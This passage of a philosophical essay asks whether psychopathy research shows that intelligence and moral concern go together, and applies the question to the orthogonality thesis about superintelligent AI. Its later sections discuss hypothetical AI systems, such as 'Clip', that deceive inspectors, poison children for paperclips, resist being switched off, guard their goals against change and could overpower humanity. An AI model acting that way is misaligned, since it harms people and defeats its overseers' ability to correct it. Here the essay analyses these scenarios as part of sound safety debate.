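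The study's title claims much more than the study showed. Fourteen psychopaths are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and Cima and colleagues used a PCL-R cutoff of 26 for psychopathy instead of the usual 30. In eight of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths were on average more willing to cause it, though not to a statistically significant degree. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether doing it was right. They didn't measure whether the men cared, but inferred that they didn't from their crimes and from what was already known about psychopaths.

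Answers may depend on whether people are asked what they would do or what is acceptable. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found that people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Koenigs and colleagues, who gave prisoners the ultimatum game, later tested prisoners on similar moral dilemmas. Psychopaths with low anxiety were more willing than other inmates to approve even personal harms when these would save more people overall. Psychopaths with high anxiety were more willing to approve impersonal harms but not personal ones.

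A willingness to sacrifice one person for five is also not clearly a mistake, since a utilitarian would recommend it. Dilemmas that philosophers disagree about are a poor test of whether someone knows right from wrong. On simpler questions, such as whether "theft" or "charity" is wrong, psychopathic people very often answer like everyone else, according to the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*.

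Psychopaths are more likely to judge differently from other people when the judgment depends on how the victim feels. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgments about causing distress. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that earlier research had found no consistent deficit in psychopaths' explicit moral judgments. In their experiment, psychopathic prisoners were more forgiving than others of people who had harmed someone by accident. Most people find it hard to excuse an accident completely when the victim has suffered badly. The psychopaths' view is perhaps fairer, but they may have reached it because the victim's suffering made little impression on them.

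Someone might also know what society condemns without condemning it himself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some American volunteers said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic people differed from others partly in what they thought society accepted and partly in what they accepted themselves. If they had only misunderstood society's standards, their answers should have been equally unusual on both questions.

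Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled the research on psychopathy and moral judgment in 2018. They found that people with more psychopathic traits answered moral questions differently, but the correlations were small, roughly between 0.1 and 0.2, which is about the size of the deficit in mind reading. These results count against both the idea that psychopaths do not understand morality and the idea that their moral judgment is entirely normal.

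### A capacity left unused

Someone like Dean can therefore probably work out that Lee is walking into a trap, see that Lee is afraid and say that robbing him is wrong. Dean may do each of these slightly less well than other prisoners. Shminux's claim that psychopaths understand suffering "very well" is too strong, but Pearce's claim that they have a "profound cognitive deficit" is much further from the evidence, at least if it means that they don't know the facts.

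Pearce has a better case if he means that psychopaths seldom think of other people's suffering. The dot task and Meffert's films both suggest that psychopaths have a capacity they don't use by default. It is unclear whether this is a deficit of ability or of motivation. A father who sleeps through his baby's crying but wakes when his phone rings can hear, yet he hasn't chosen to ignore the baby and may be horrified in the morning. If Dean's failure to think about Lee is similar, he lacks something other than knowledge, but it would be misleading to say that he considered Lee's suffering and didn't care.

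We could find out by changing what Dean stands to gain. If he starts working out what Lee knows as soon as there is money in it, without anyone telling him to, then he can direct his own attention and had no interest in directing it at Lee. *Thinking about Others' Minds* favours this reading, and suggests that psychopaths take other people's perspectives when it helps them and ignore them when it doesn't. But Drayton's and Meffert's experiments *told* people to take another's perspective and did not vary the reward for doing so. They therefore show that psychopaths have the capacity, but not why they don't use it unprompted.

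Inattention to other people's feelings could also be either a cause or a result of indifference to them. A child who rarely notices distress may never learn to mind it, as Blair's theory suggests. Or a child who gets nothing out of other people's happiness may have no reason to think about them, and so never form the habit. Either child could grow up to be an adult like Dean, and tests of adults can't show which came first.

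Pearce's view would be better supported if psychopaths who were made to empathise then gave up something to help the sufferer. Meffert and colleagues measured brain activity but not whether participants helped anyone, so their results don't settle this. But inattention can't explain every case, because the torturer described earlier has to think about his victim's pain the whole time.

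## Whether psychopaths reason badly in general

Suppose Dean helps the two men rob Lee and gets a forty-dollar watch as his share. The guards find it in his cell, and he loses his chance of being paroled next month. Dean was nearly as careless about his own interests as he was about Lee's. If people who are indifferent to others usually run their own lives badly too, then concern and intelligence may depend on each other, and shminux was wrong to think that psychopaths keep their full intelligence.

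### Reason or feeling

Philosophers have used men like Dean to test moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason and that people grasp them by reasoning. Moral sentimentalists think that moral judgment depends on emotion. In *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), Shaun Nichols argued that the evidence favours the sentimentalists. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, describes his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

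1. Psychopaths have trouble telling moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from mere conventions.
2. They don't seem to have trouble reasoning. Very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can tell the two kinds of rule apart, though they presumably reason less well.
3. Psychopaths do have abnormal emotions.
4. So the ability they lack probably depends on emotion. People make basic moral judgments by applying rules against things that would upset them anyway.

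Aharoni and his colleagues' work with prisoners has since weakened the first claim. Nichols's rationalist critics mostly attacked the second.

In *Moral Unreason* (2005), Heidi Maibom argued that psychopaths' practical reason is defective too. She started from Kant's principle that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power. She added others, such as that a person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with the foreseeable results of acting on them. Psychopaths are impulsive, overrate their own abilities and keep doing things that have stopped working. Maibom thought someone with these faults would also be bad at the reasoning that Kantians regard as the basis of morality, which includes asking whether everyone could act as he proposes to.

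Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also defended rationalism. She thinks a psychopath is rational only in the short term, if at all. He may plan in the morning to become a professional athlete and in the afternoon to become a doctor, without training for either. In an example she takes from Robert Hare, a man on his way to a party wanted beer but had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk home for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, badly injuring the attendant.

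Zavaliy (2012) replies in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling such people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. The charge is hard to prove in the case of the robbery, which was a terrible way to get beer if the man cared about staying out of prison, but may have been quite a good one if he cared only about the next hour. Kennett can say that a rational person has to care about more than the next hour, but then she needs an argument like Nagel's about prudence, and Hare's story doesn't contain one.

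### What autistic people show

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Kennett noted that people commonly explain psychopaths' amorality by their lack of empathy. But autistic people are also said to lack empathy, and many have a strong sense of duty. Kennett concluded that a regard for reasons matters more to morality than empathy does. According to Wonderly, she thinks the psychopath's "indifference to reason is the key to his behavior".

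Her argument depends on what autistic people lack. On average, they do worse than others on tests of working out what people think, though they vary a great deal. Much less evidence suggests that they lack concern, and in the study of boys described earlier, the autistic boys expected to care more about a victim than the boys with psychopathic tendencies did. Some differences that researchers once attributed to autism may come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019) estimated that it affects about half of autistic people and 5% of others. When Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned people's brains while someone close to them was in pain, weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself.

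The difficulty may also be partly mutual. The blog Critical Neurodiversity (2020) argues that non-autistic people have a limited ability to empathise with autistic people, and that philosophers have too readily assumed that the fault lies only with autistic people. Experimental support is mixed. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had people pass a story along a chain, and found that groups of autistic people did as well as groups of non-autistic people, while mixed groups lost more of the story. When they repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, the mixed groups did no worse than the others.

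Autistic people can also be strict about right and wrong when it costs them money. Yang Hu and colleagues (2021) offered volunteers money on the condition that a bad cause also received some. Autistic volunteers turned down more of these offers than non-autistic volunteers did, even in private.

So Kennett is right that someone can be strongly moral without being good at working out what others think and feel. But most autistic people also care about others, so this doesn't show that they are moral because of their regard for reasons. Victoria McGeer argued in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008) that even an autistic person's devotion to rules may come from feeling, such as a passion for order. The comparison with psychopaths suggests that concern matters more than cognitive empathy, which a sentimentalist could accept.

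### Learning from punishment

Maibom's best evidence that psychopaths reason badly came from experiments on learning. Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, describe the main ones. In 1957 David Lykken had people find their way through a "mental maze" with 20 decision points. At each point they could press one of four levers. Only one lever moved them on, and one of the other three gave them an electric shock. Psychopaths were worse than other people at learning to avoid the shocks.

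This need not have been a failure of reasoning. Apart from the shock, pressing the lever that gave it was no worse for getting through the maze than pressing either of the other two wrong levers. The psychopaths in Lykken's study learned the route itself about as well as everyone else. Perhaps they didn't mind the shocks much. Frank Schmauk (1970) found that psychopaths learned to avoid mistakes well enough when the punishment was losing money.

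Psychopaths do sometimes lose money by failing to learn. Joseph Newman and David Kosson reported a well-known example in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986). Prisoners saw a series of numbers and had to find out by trial and error which ones to respond to. In one version, they won money for responding to the right numbers and lost money for responding to the wrong ones. In the other, they could only avoid losing money. The psychopaths responded to more of the wrong numbers than other prisoners did in the first version, but did as well as them in the second. They could learn from punishment, but apparently did so less well when they were also pursuing a reward.

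Newman and his colleagues then tried a card game. Each player began with ten chips and could stop whenever he liked. A face card or an ace won him a chip, and a number card lost him one. Nine of the first ten cards were winners, then eight of the next ten, and so on until the last ten all lost. A player who stopped after 40 or 50 cards would have 30 chips, and one who played all 100 would have none. Psychopaths tended to play for too long. But when they were shown their results so far and had to wait five seconds before each decision, they stopped about as soon as the other prisoners did.

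Newman's explanation, the response modulation hypothesis, is that psychopaths have trouble noticing information that isn't part of what they are trying to do. A psychopath intent on winning the next chip would not notice that he has been losing for some time. The hypothesis might also explain why Dean overlooks both Lee's fear and his own parole. If so, the same fault of attention would make him both callous and imprudent.

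*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015), a meta-analysis of 94 samples, found a correlation of about 0.2 between psychopathy and the difficulty the hypothesis predicts. If that is accurate, about 56% of the more psychopathic half of a population would be in the worse half at these tasks. But there were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and the findings varied from task to task. The evidence somewhat supports a link between psychopathy and attention, but it doesn't show that inattention is the main cause.

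It is also unclear whether psychopaths have trouble only with punishment. Blair et al. (2006) point out that theories based on punishment predict normal or even superior learning from rewards. In their experiment, psychopathic men were worse both at choosing the larger of two rewards and at choosing the smaller of two punishments.

The Iowa gambling task tests whether people learn to give up a large immediate reward to avoid larger losses later. Players choose 100 cards from four decks. Ten cards from either of two tempting decks pay $1,000 in play money but cost $1,250, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from either of the other two pay $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Some studies found that psychopaths chose the tempting decks too often. William Schmitt and colleagues (1999) gave a version of the task to prisoners and found no such difference between psychopaths and the others.

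Jurjako and Malatesti argue that none of this shows that psychopaths are irrational in Maibom's sense. Kant's principle requires a person to will the means that are in his power, and a psychopath who hasn't noticed what the means are can't will them. They compare him to a blind person who picks apples by taste. The blind person would fail a test of choosing good apples by colour, but nobody would call him irrational. In a later article, they add that the available evidence doesn't show failures of reasoning that appear across different situations.

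This is a good defence of psychopaths' rationality, but it helps shminux less, because a man who keeps failing to notice that he is losing is bad at prediction and planning, the skills Bostrom calls intelligence. A better defence for shminux is that psychopaths stop failing when the situation changes a little. A five-second delay would not help someone who could not work out when to stop. The games are also very simple. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* reports that most earlier studies offered only two options, while real decisions often involve many.

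### Intelligence scores

Research gives little support to the idea that psychopaths are especially intelligent. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, listed good intelligence among its features, and films about brilliant murderers have encouraged the idea. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples of people who had taken tests of mental ability and filled in questionnaires on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others). They found little or no relation between ability and these traits.

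A later meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), found that people with more psychopathic traits scored slightly lower on intelligence tests, with a correlation of about −0.07. Someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy, which is higher than about 84% of people, would be expected to score about one IQ point below average. So psychopaths are not usually geniuses, but their indifference comes with almost no deficit in the abilities that these tests measure.

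IQ tests leave out a great deal. They give people clear problems with correct answers, so they don't measure whether someone will notice a problem without being prompted. Dean didn't think about his parole at all. Some patients with brain damage are much better at solving problems they are given than at noticing problems themselves.

### Knowing the rules and choosing badly

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had a brain tumour removed at 35. The operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region mentioned earlier in connection with the ultimatum game. His intelligence scores stayed very high, but he lost one job after another, put his savings into a bad business and went bankrupt. He could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, comparing the menus and seating plans of several restaurants.

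EVR still knew how people should behave. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) tested how well he could think of ways to deal with awkward social situations, predict the results and reason about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as other people. Damasio and his colleagues called the condition acquired sociopathy, and thought such patients had lost the bodily feelings that normally warn people away from bad options. The philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients as evidence against moral internalism, because they seem to make normal moral judgments but are no longer inclined to act on them.

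If Damasio is right, people need some feeling to make sensible choices for themselves. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, uses Damasio's work to defend rationalism. Coates thinks that feelings are involved in responding to reasons. A psychopath's lack of feeling might then make him bad at responding to reasons, including reasons to look after himself. If so, Nichols could no longer treat that lack of feeling as evidence that psychopaths' reason is intact. This is probably a better defence than Maibom's, because it doesn't depend on psychopaths being bad at reasoning in general.

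EVR is not much like Dean, though. His decisions mostly hurt himself and his family, and nobody described him as a cruel man who enjoyed exploiting people. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two patients who are more like Dean, both of whom suffered brain damage before they could talk. One was a woman who was run over by a car at 15 months, and the other was a man who had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence scores. Both lied, stole, neglected their own children and showed little remorse, and neither could keep a job or plan ahead. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning.

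EVR had learned the rules before his operation, whereas these two may never have been able to learn them properly. One kind of injury had apparently damaged their prudence, their concern for others and their moral understanding. This is some of the best evidence that the three have a common basis, though it comes from only two people. Their general intelligence, as measured by tests, still seems to have remained intact.

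### What the diagnosis builds in

Some of the link between callousness and poor planning comes from the way psychologists measure psychopathy. The lifestyle and antisocial items on the PCL-R, which include impulsivity and unrealistic goals, can contribute 20 of the 30 points usually needed for the diagnosis. So when Maibom and Kennett say that psychopaths are impulsive and have unrealistic goals, they are partly repeating the diagnostic criteria. A fairer test would be whether callousness and lack of remorse predict bad planning among people who are equally impulsive.

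Studying prisoners makes this worse. Suppose there are 100 callous men, half of them careful and half careless. If 10% of the careful men and 60% of the careless ones end up in prison, a researcher there will meet 5 careful men and 30 careless ones. She might conclude that callousness makes people careless, although she would have found no such link outside prison. Comparing psychopaths with other prisoners helps, because many of the other prisoners are probably there partly through carelessness too. But the comparison can hide a real deficit, since both groups may plan worse than people outside.

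In *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argued that philosophers tend to rely on striking findings and clinical stories that suit their arguments, and pay too little attention to conflicting results. The petrol station robbery shows how easily this can happen. Kennett took this one anecdote from a popular book by Hare and used it in 2006 and again in 2008 with Steve Matthews, when they called the robbery "stupid" as well as immoral. Even if the robbery was stupid, plenty of prisoners who aren't psychopaths have done equally stupid things. Maibom herself later warned against drawing quick conclusions from psychopathy about empathy and decision-making.

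The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen goes much further in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025). He argues that decades of research have failed to confirm the main beliefs about psychopaths, such as that they have no conscience, can't respond to treatment and are exceptionally dangerous. He thinks the diagnosis does real harm in courts and prisons, and that psychologists should stop using it. If he is right, Nichols and Maibom were arguing about people who have little in common except a high score, and shminux's example of the clever, unfeeling psychopath is largely a myth.

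Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that it can be useful without picking out a separate kind of person. Blood pressure is also a matter of degree, and doctors still learn from measuring it. High PCL-R scores do go with a somewhat greater risk of reoffending, but so does a long criminal record, which itself raises the score. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, still regards psychopathy as a well-studied clinical construct. Defenders can also say that most of the studies were too small to detect a moderate difference, so their failure to find one proves little.

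Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, agrees that attempts to show that psychopaths can't make moral judgments have largely failed, but he blames researchers' assumption that moral judgment is a single kind of thing that a person could lack.

Larsen's criticism is stronger against sweeping claims about what all psychopaths lack than against the claim that more callous people tend to do slightly worse on some tests. But such weak correlations do little to show that indifference and stupidity go together.

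### Railton's common root

Someone could grant all these doubts about psychopaths and still think that learning about the world and learning to be moral depend on each other. The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, makes the best case for this. He asks how an artificial system could become sensitive to ethical concerns, and looks for an answer in the way children do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

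1. A baby learns by predicting what will happen next and correcting its mistakes. To predict well, it has to build a model of the world, and the most important things in its world are other people.
2. It does better if its model isn't centred on itself. Just as an animal looking for food benefits from a map that shows more than its own position, a child benefits from understanding what other people want and believe, even when they differ from the child.
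3. It also has to trust before it has proof. A baby that refused to rely on its eyes until it had confirmed that they worked would never learn anything. The same is true if it refuses to rely on the people around it.
4. Humans solve most hard problems together. They share language and knowledge, which they can do only because most of them are usually willing to cooperate and tell the truth.
5. Moral judgment uses the same abilities. To treat someone well, a person has to understand what the other wants, what an action will do to him and who can be trusted.
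6. So if a system learned to respond to evidence in this way, its sensitivity to ethical concerns might be part of its general intelligence, and "not easily removed without serious impairment" of the rest.

Railton supports the fifth step with research on children and with his own students' answers to moral dilemmas. By the age of three or four, children in many cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, so they don't seem to be just repeating what adults taught them. Children who are better at understanding other minds also tend to get on better with their peers.

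Railton's classroom polls suggest that adults judge an act partly by modelling the sort of person who would do it. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a man across the track, so that he steps in front of it and dies. Between 60% and 70% of the students said you shouldn't beckon. In another case, you wave the five workers out of the way, but another man sees you, steps in the same direction and is killed. Here 70–90% said you should wave. Most said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton admits that the polls are only suggestive, but they fit his view that people use the same models to judge actions and to predict whom they can rely on.

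Railton's argument doesn't require a machine to have feelings. He thinks that a system could model what other people want and give their goals "intrinsic weight" when it compared possible plans. But Clip gives those goals no intrinsic weight, however accurately it models them. The first two steps of Railton's argument explain why an intelligent system would learn to *detect* ethically relevant features of a situation, but not why it would respond to them as a good person would.

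In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung similarly objects that a superintelligence might be excellent at moral reasoning but have no motive to act on it. He argues that to defeat the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton might answer that default trust and cooperation are such goals, at least for a baby. Dung also allows that intelligence and final goals may be closely connected in humans but not in AI systems.

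Railton offers psychopathy as suggestive evidence that concern for others is connected to the ability to solve problems. He cites research linking psychopathy to poor attention, poor impulse control and trouble imagining bad outcomes, and he also cites studies of general intelligence. But these links are mostly weak, and the psychopathy checklist itself accounts for some of them. If removing concern for others seriously damaged a mind's ability to solve problems, callous people should do much worse than they do.

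A strong connection in humans would still be weak evidence about other designs, because it might result from how human brains are organized. People who lose their speech after a stroke often lose the use of their right hand too, since in most people the left side of the brain controls both, but a machine could talk without a right hand. Similarly, the two patients with early brain damage may have lost prudence and concern together because humans happen to use one brain region for both.

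Railton's third and fourth steps don't depend on human anatomy, so they are more likely to apply to machines. He accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but points out that they exploit a knowledge-sharing community they could not build themselves. Self-driving cars that shared everything they learned would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data to themselves. Railton therefore thinks that even a superintelligence should see that humans are more valuable as partners than as servants or "fodder".

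He is right that cooperation helps a group learn, but an agent can cooperate with some and not others. People have built universities and hospitals together while keeping slaves. A machine might need human partners for a while and later get more help from other machines. A thousand copies of Clip could trust one another completely and share everything they discovered about steel, rivers and inspectors, while the waste from their factories kept making the children ill.

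## Whether knowing what is right would change a superintelligence's goals

Suppose that one copy of Clip reads all of moral philosophy while working out how people will react to the polluted river. It predicts that people will call the pollution wrong, and it also concludes that poisoning children really is wrong. Railton hoped that concern for others would grow along with a system's intelligence, but someone could also argue that Clip would begin to care at this point, because nobody can know that an act is wrong without caring at least a little.

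The mathematician Olle Häggström worked out what this argument needs. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treated moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, called the full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The argument runs as follows:

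1. Some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires will act on it.
4. So a superintelligence would do what is right, whatever goal its builders had given it.

Häggström is sceptical, remarking that if all this were true, the universe would be a beautifully benign place, since its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently clever arrangement of matter tried to make things better. He also shows why knowing what is right would not be enough unless that knowledge motivated a machine to act on it. A machine that cared only about winning at the board game Go could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave less pleasure and more suffering in the world, and still care only about Go.

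Even if the argument succeeded, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality might be to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this morality would turn all the matter it could reach, including human beings, into something like Pearce's utilitronium.

### What philosophers believe

Dung notes that the argument's premises are fairly popular. He reports how specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers:

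| Question | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

(Each row adds up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because some philosophers gave more than one answer.) The survey had no question about whether moral truths can be known, but Dung says few philosophers in current debates deny that they can be.

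The argument depends on both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to reject internalism. That makes sense, since the more a moral truth resembles a fact about chemistry, the easier it is to imagine someone knowing it and not caring.

### The amoralist

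Internalism also has stronger and weaker versions. Strong internalists hold that if Ruth sincerely judges that she ought to drive Martin to the dentist, she must be motivated to do it. Conditional internalists hold this only about people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. They could accept that if Ruth were severely depressed, she might know that she ought to help but feel no inclination to.

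Conditional internalism therefore gives little reassurance about Clip, which is far from psychologically normal. Clip's intelligence also doesn't guarantee that it would be practically rational, if practical rationality includes responding to moral reasons.

The standard objection to strong internalism is the amoralist, someone who can say correctly what morality requires but is unmoved by it. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on honesty, give her students wise advice and steal from their scholarship fund without a qualm. She would still seem to know that stealing is wrong.

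Strong internalists reply that the professor doesn't really judge stealing to be wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare (not Robert Hare, who developed the psychopathy checklist) suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. On his view, when the professor calls stealing "wrong", she means roughly that other people call it wrong. Other internalists say that she isn't fully competent with moral words.

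Dung points out that none of them denies that such a professor could exist. They deny only that what she does counts as moral judgment, and she has taken the students' money whether it counts or not. Similarly, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong, explain why better than any philosopher, and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it never made a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

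Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly argues that producing satisfying moral judgments is not enough for an AI to have an ethics of its own. The AI would also have to derive its own principles, intend to act on them and revise them when they conflict. An AI that met these conditions would want to do what it thought right, but only because intending to act on its principles is one of the conditions.

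### Could Clip master the concept of wrongness?

A determined internalist could reply to Dung that it may be impossible to master the concept of wrongness without being moved by it, just as someone who had never been amused could not fully grasp what "funny" means. On this view, the professor and Clip would both have failed to understand wrongness. But a superintelligence should be able to master a concept that most ten-year-olds have, so it would be moved by it.

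This is a better argument, because it makes motivation part of understanding. Dung replies only briefly that the amoralist's failure to make moral judgments is independent of her intelligence. An internalist can reply that she has failed to master a concept, which is exactly the kind of failure intelligence is supposed to prevent.

I think Dung's answer is right, but it needs more support. On this internalist's own view, the professor lacks a motive, and studying harder would only improve her command of the inverted-commas concept. An atheist who specialises in canon law can tell which acts the Catholic Church counts as sins better than most Catholics can, and he could use this knowledge to blackmail a bishop without regarding anything as a sin himself.

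He might still be missing something, because if the Church were mistaken about a sin, his expertise would lead him to repeat the mistake. Likewise, if there are moral truths that no human has discovered, a Clip that knew only what people call wrong might never find them. The internalist could then say that Clip is ignorant of part of reality, which is close to what Pearce said about pain. But this ignorance would not make Clip any worse at steelmaking or deception. Bostrom allows for this case too, saying that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking some faculty that full comprehension requires.

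The internalist could insist that such an agent isn't really superintelligent. Its builders would then have to find out whether their machine was superintelligent in the internalist's sense, and they couldn't tell from its ability to outwit them.

Suppose Clip does make a sincere moral judgment and is moved by it. Most internalists claim only that a moral judgment brings *some* motivation, but Häggström's argument works only if that motivation is strong enough to determine what the agent does. In the factory example, dumping the waste instead of filtering it gives an expected 7.5 million more paperclips and 335 more illnesses. If Clip now counted each illness as equal to the loss of 1,000 paperclips, it would still prefer dumping by the equivalent of more than 7 million paperclips. It would install the filter only if it counted each illness as worse than the loss of about 22,400 paperclips.

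### Stepping back from the game

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the case for danger at an earlier stage. They set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it could wipe us out.

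They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would escape human control if it had *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it. A machine could have any goal if it had only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal without questioning it. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

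They illustrate the difference with a chess computer. An ordinary one has no information about anything outside the board and threatens nobody. The dangerous one in the stories realises that it would win more games if it had more electricity and nobody could switch it off. To realise this, it has to consider its situation beyond the board. People can take a still broader view. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

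Müller and Cannon then list thoughts that a superintelligent Go machine might have. Writers who fear AI assume it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

It is a good challenge, because a machine that could never think about anything outside the game would be much less dangerous. But Häggström answers that a superintelligence could have both thoughts without accepting both. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept some claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means more important to the machine, the second thought is false, and the machine would be right to reject it. If it means more important by some objective standard, the machine might agree and still not care, which brings back the dispute about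 internalism.

Dung similarly replies that the machine may be able to reconsider its goal but needs a motive to change it, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will usually have none. Bostrom (2006) also thought that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations.

Müller and Cannon can point out that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. But they also say that we often do this when our goals conflict. A father who turns down a promotion to spend more time with his children has given up one aim for another he already had, but Clip has no second aim that could give it a reason to change the first.

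Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers sometimes starve to death for a cause. He argues more plausibly that humans may differ from machines in how closely their intelligence and goals are connected.

AI may not need fully general intelligence to be dangerous. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important fields. Müller and Cannon deny that highly capable instrumental AI would be superintelligence, but they accept that it could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

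### Whether Clip would change its own goal

Suppose Clip can rewrite its goal before deciding what to do about the waste. It could keep its goal, adopt Mercy's goal of preventing illness, or adopt the mixed goal described earlier, which counts both paperclips and illnesses. It can predict what it would do in each case:

| Goal Clip would have | What it would then do | Expected paperclips | Expected number of people ill |
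|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | Dump the waste | 17 million | 340 |
| Mixed | Filter the waste | 9.5 million | 5 |
| Mercy's | Close the factory | 0 | 0 |

Clip has to make this choice with the goal it has now, so it compares the numbers of paperclips and keeps its goal. In symbols, an agent that scores outcomes with U will replace U with some other goal V only if

E[U | adopt V] > E[U | keep U]

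where E means the expected value. U appears on both sides because V has no say until the agent has adopted it. The same reasoning protects good goals. If someone offered Mercy a goal like Clip's, Mercy would foresee 340 people falling ill and refuse.

Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and expects it in agents with many different final goals. But he also describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change what it wants:

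- Other agents can see its goals, and it would get better deals if they could see that it really wanted to keep its promises.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It already has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

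In footnotes he adds that an agent may need to restate its goal when its picture of the world changes. He also says that an agent might adopt a more altruistic goal if it treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose, because adopting that goal would suggest that the others had done the same.

Häggström gives a dramatic example of another agent's preferences changing a goal. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to start caring about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maximiser obeys, because that leads to more paperclips. (Häggström notes that an agent using functional decision theory, a newer theory meant partly to protect agents against blackmail, might refuse.)

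A smaller threat could work on Clip. Suppose inspectors can read its goal, and if it doesn't adopt the mixed goal, they will close the factory with probability p before anything is made. Clip can then expect 17(1 − p) million paperclips if it keeps its current goal and 9.5 million if it changes, so it should change if p is above about 0.44.

None of these changes happens because the agent has discovered that its goal is wrong. A desire to become compassionate could make an agent better, but the agent would already need to have that desire.

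The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is more worthwhile than making paperclips, and switch goals. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had really been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up, not to maximise them. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, and if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, perhaps no superintelligence can. Calculating what an agent like Clip would do therefore doesn't establish that a superintelligence could be like Clip.

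### An agent that doesn't know what it wants

Real goals are seldom as clear as Clip's. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a machine with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal was, and that this could make it ethical. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can spell out a complicated goal completely in advance. "Make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody can ever use because the machine has turned everyone into paperclips.
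2. So the machine has to learn what its final goal is.
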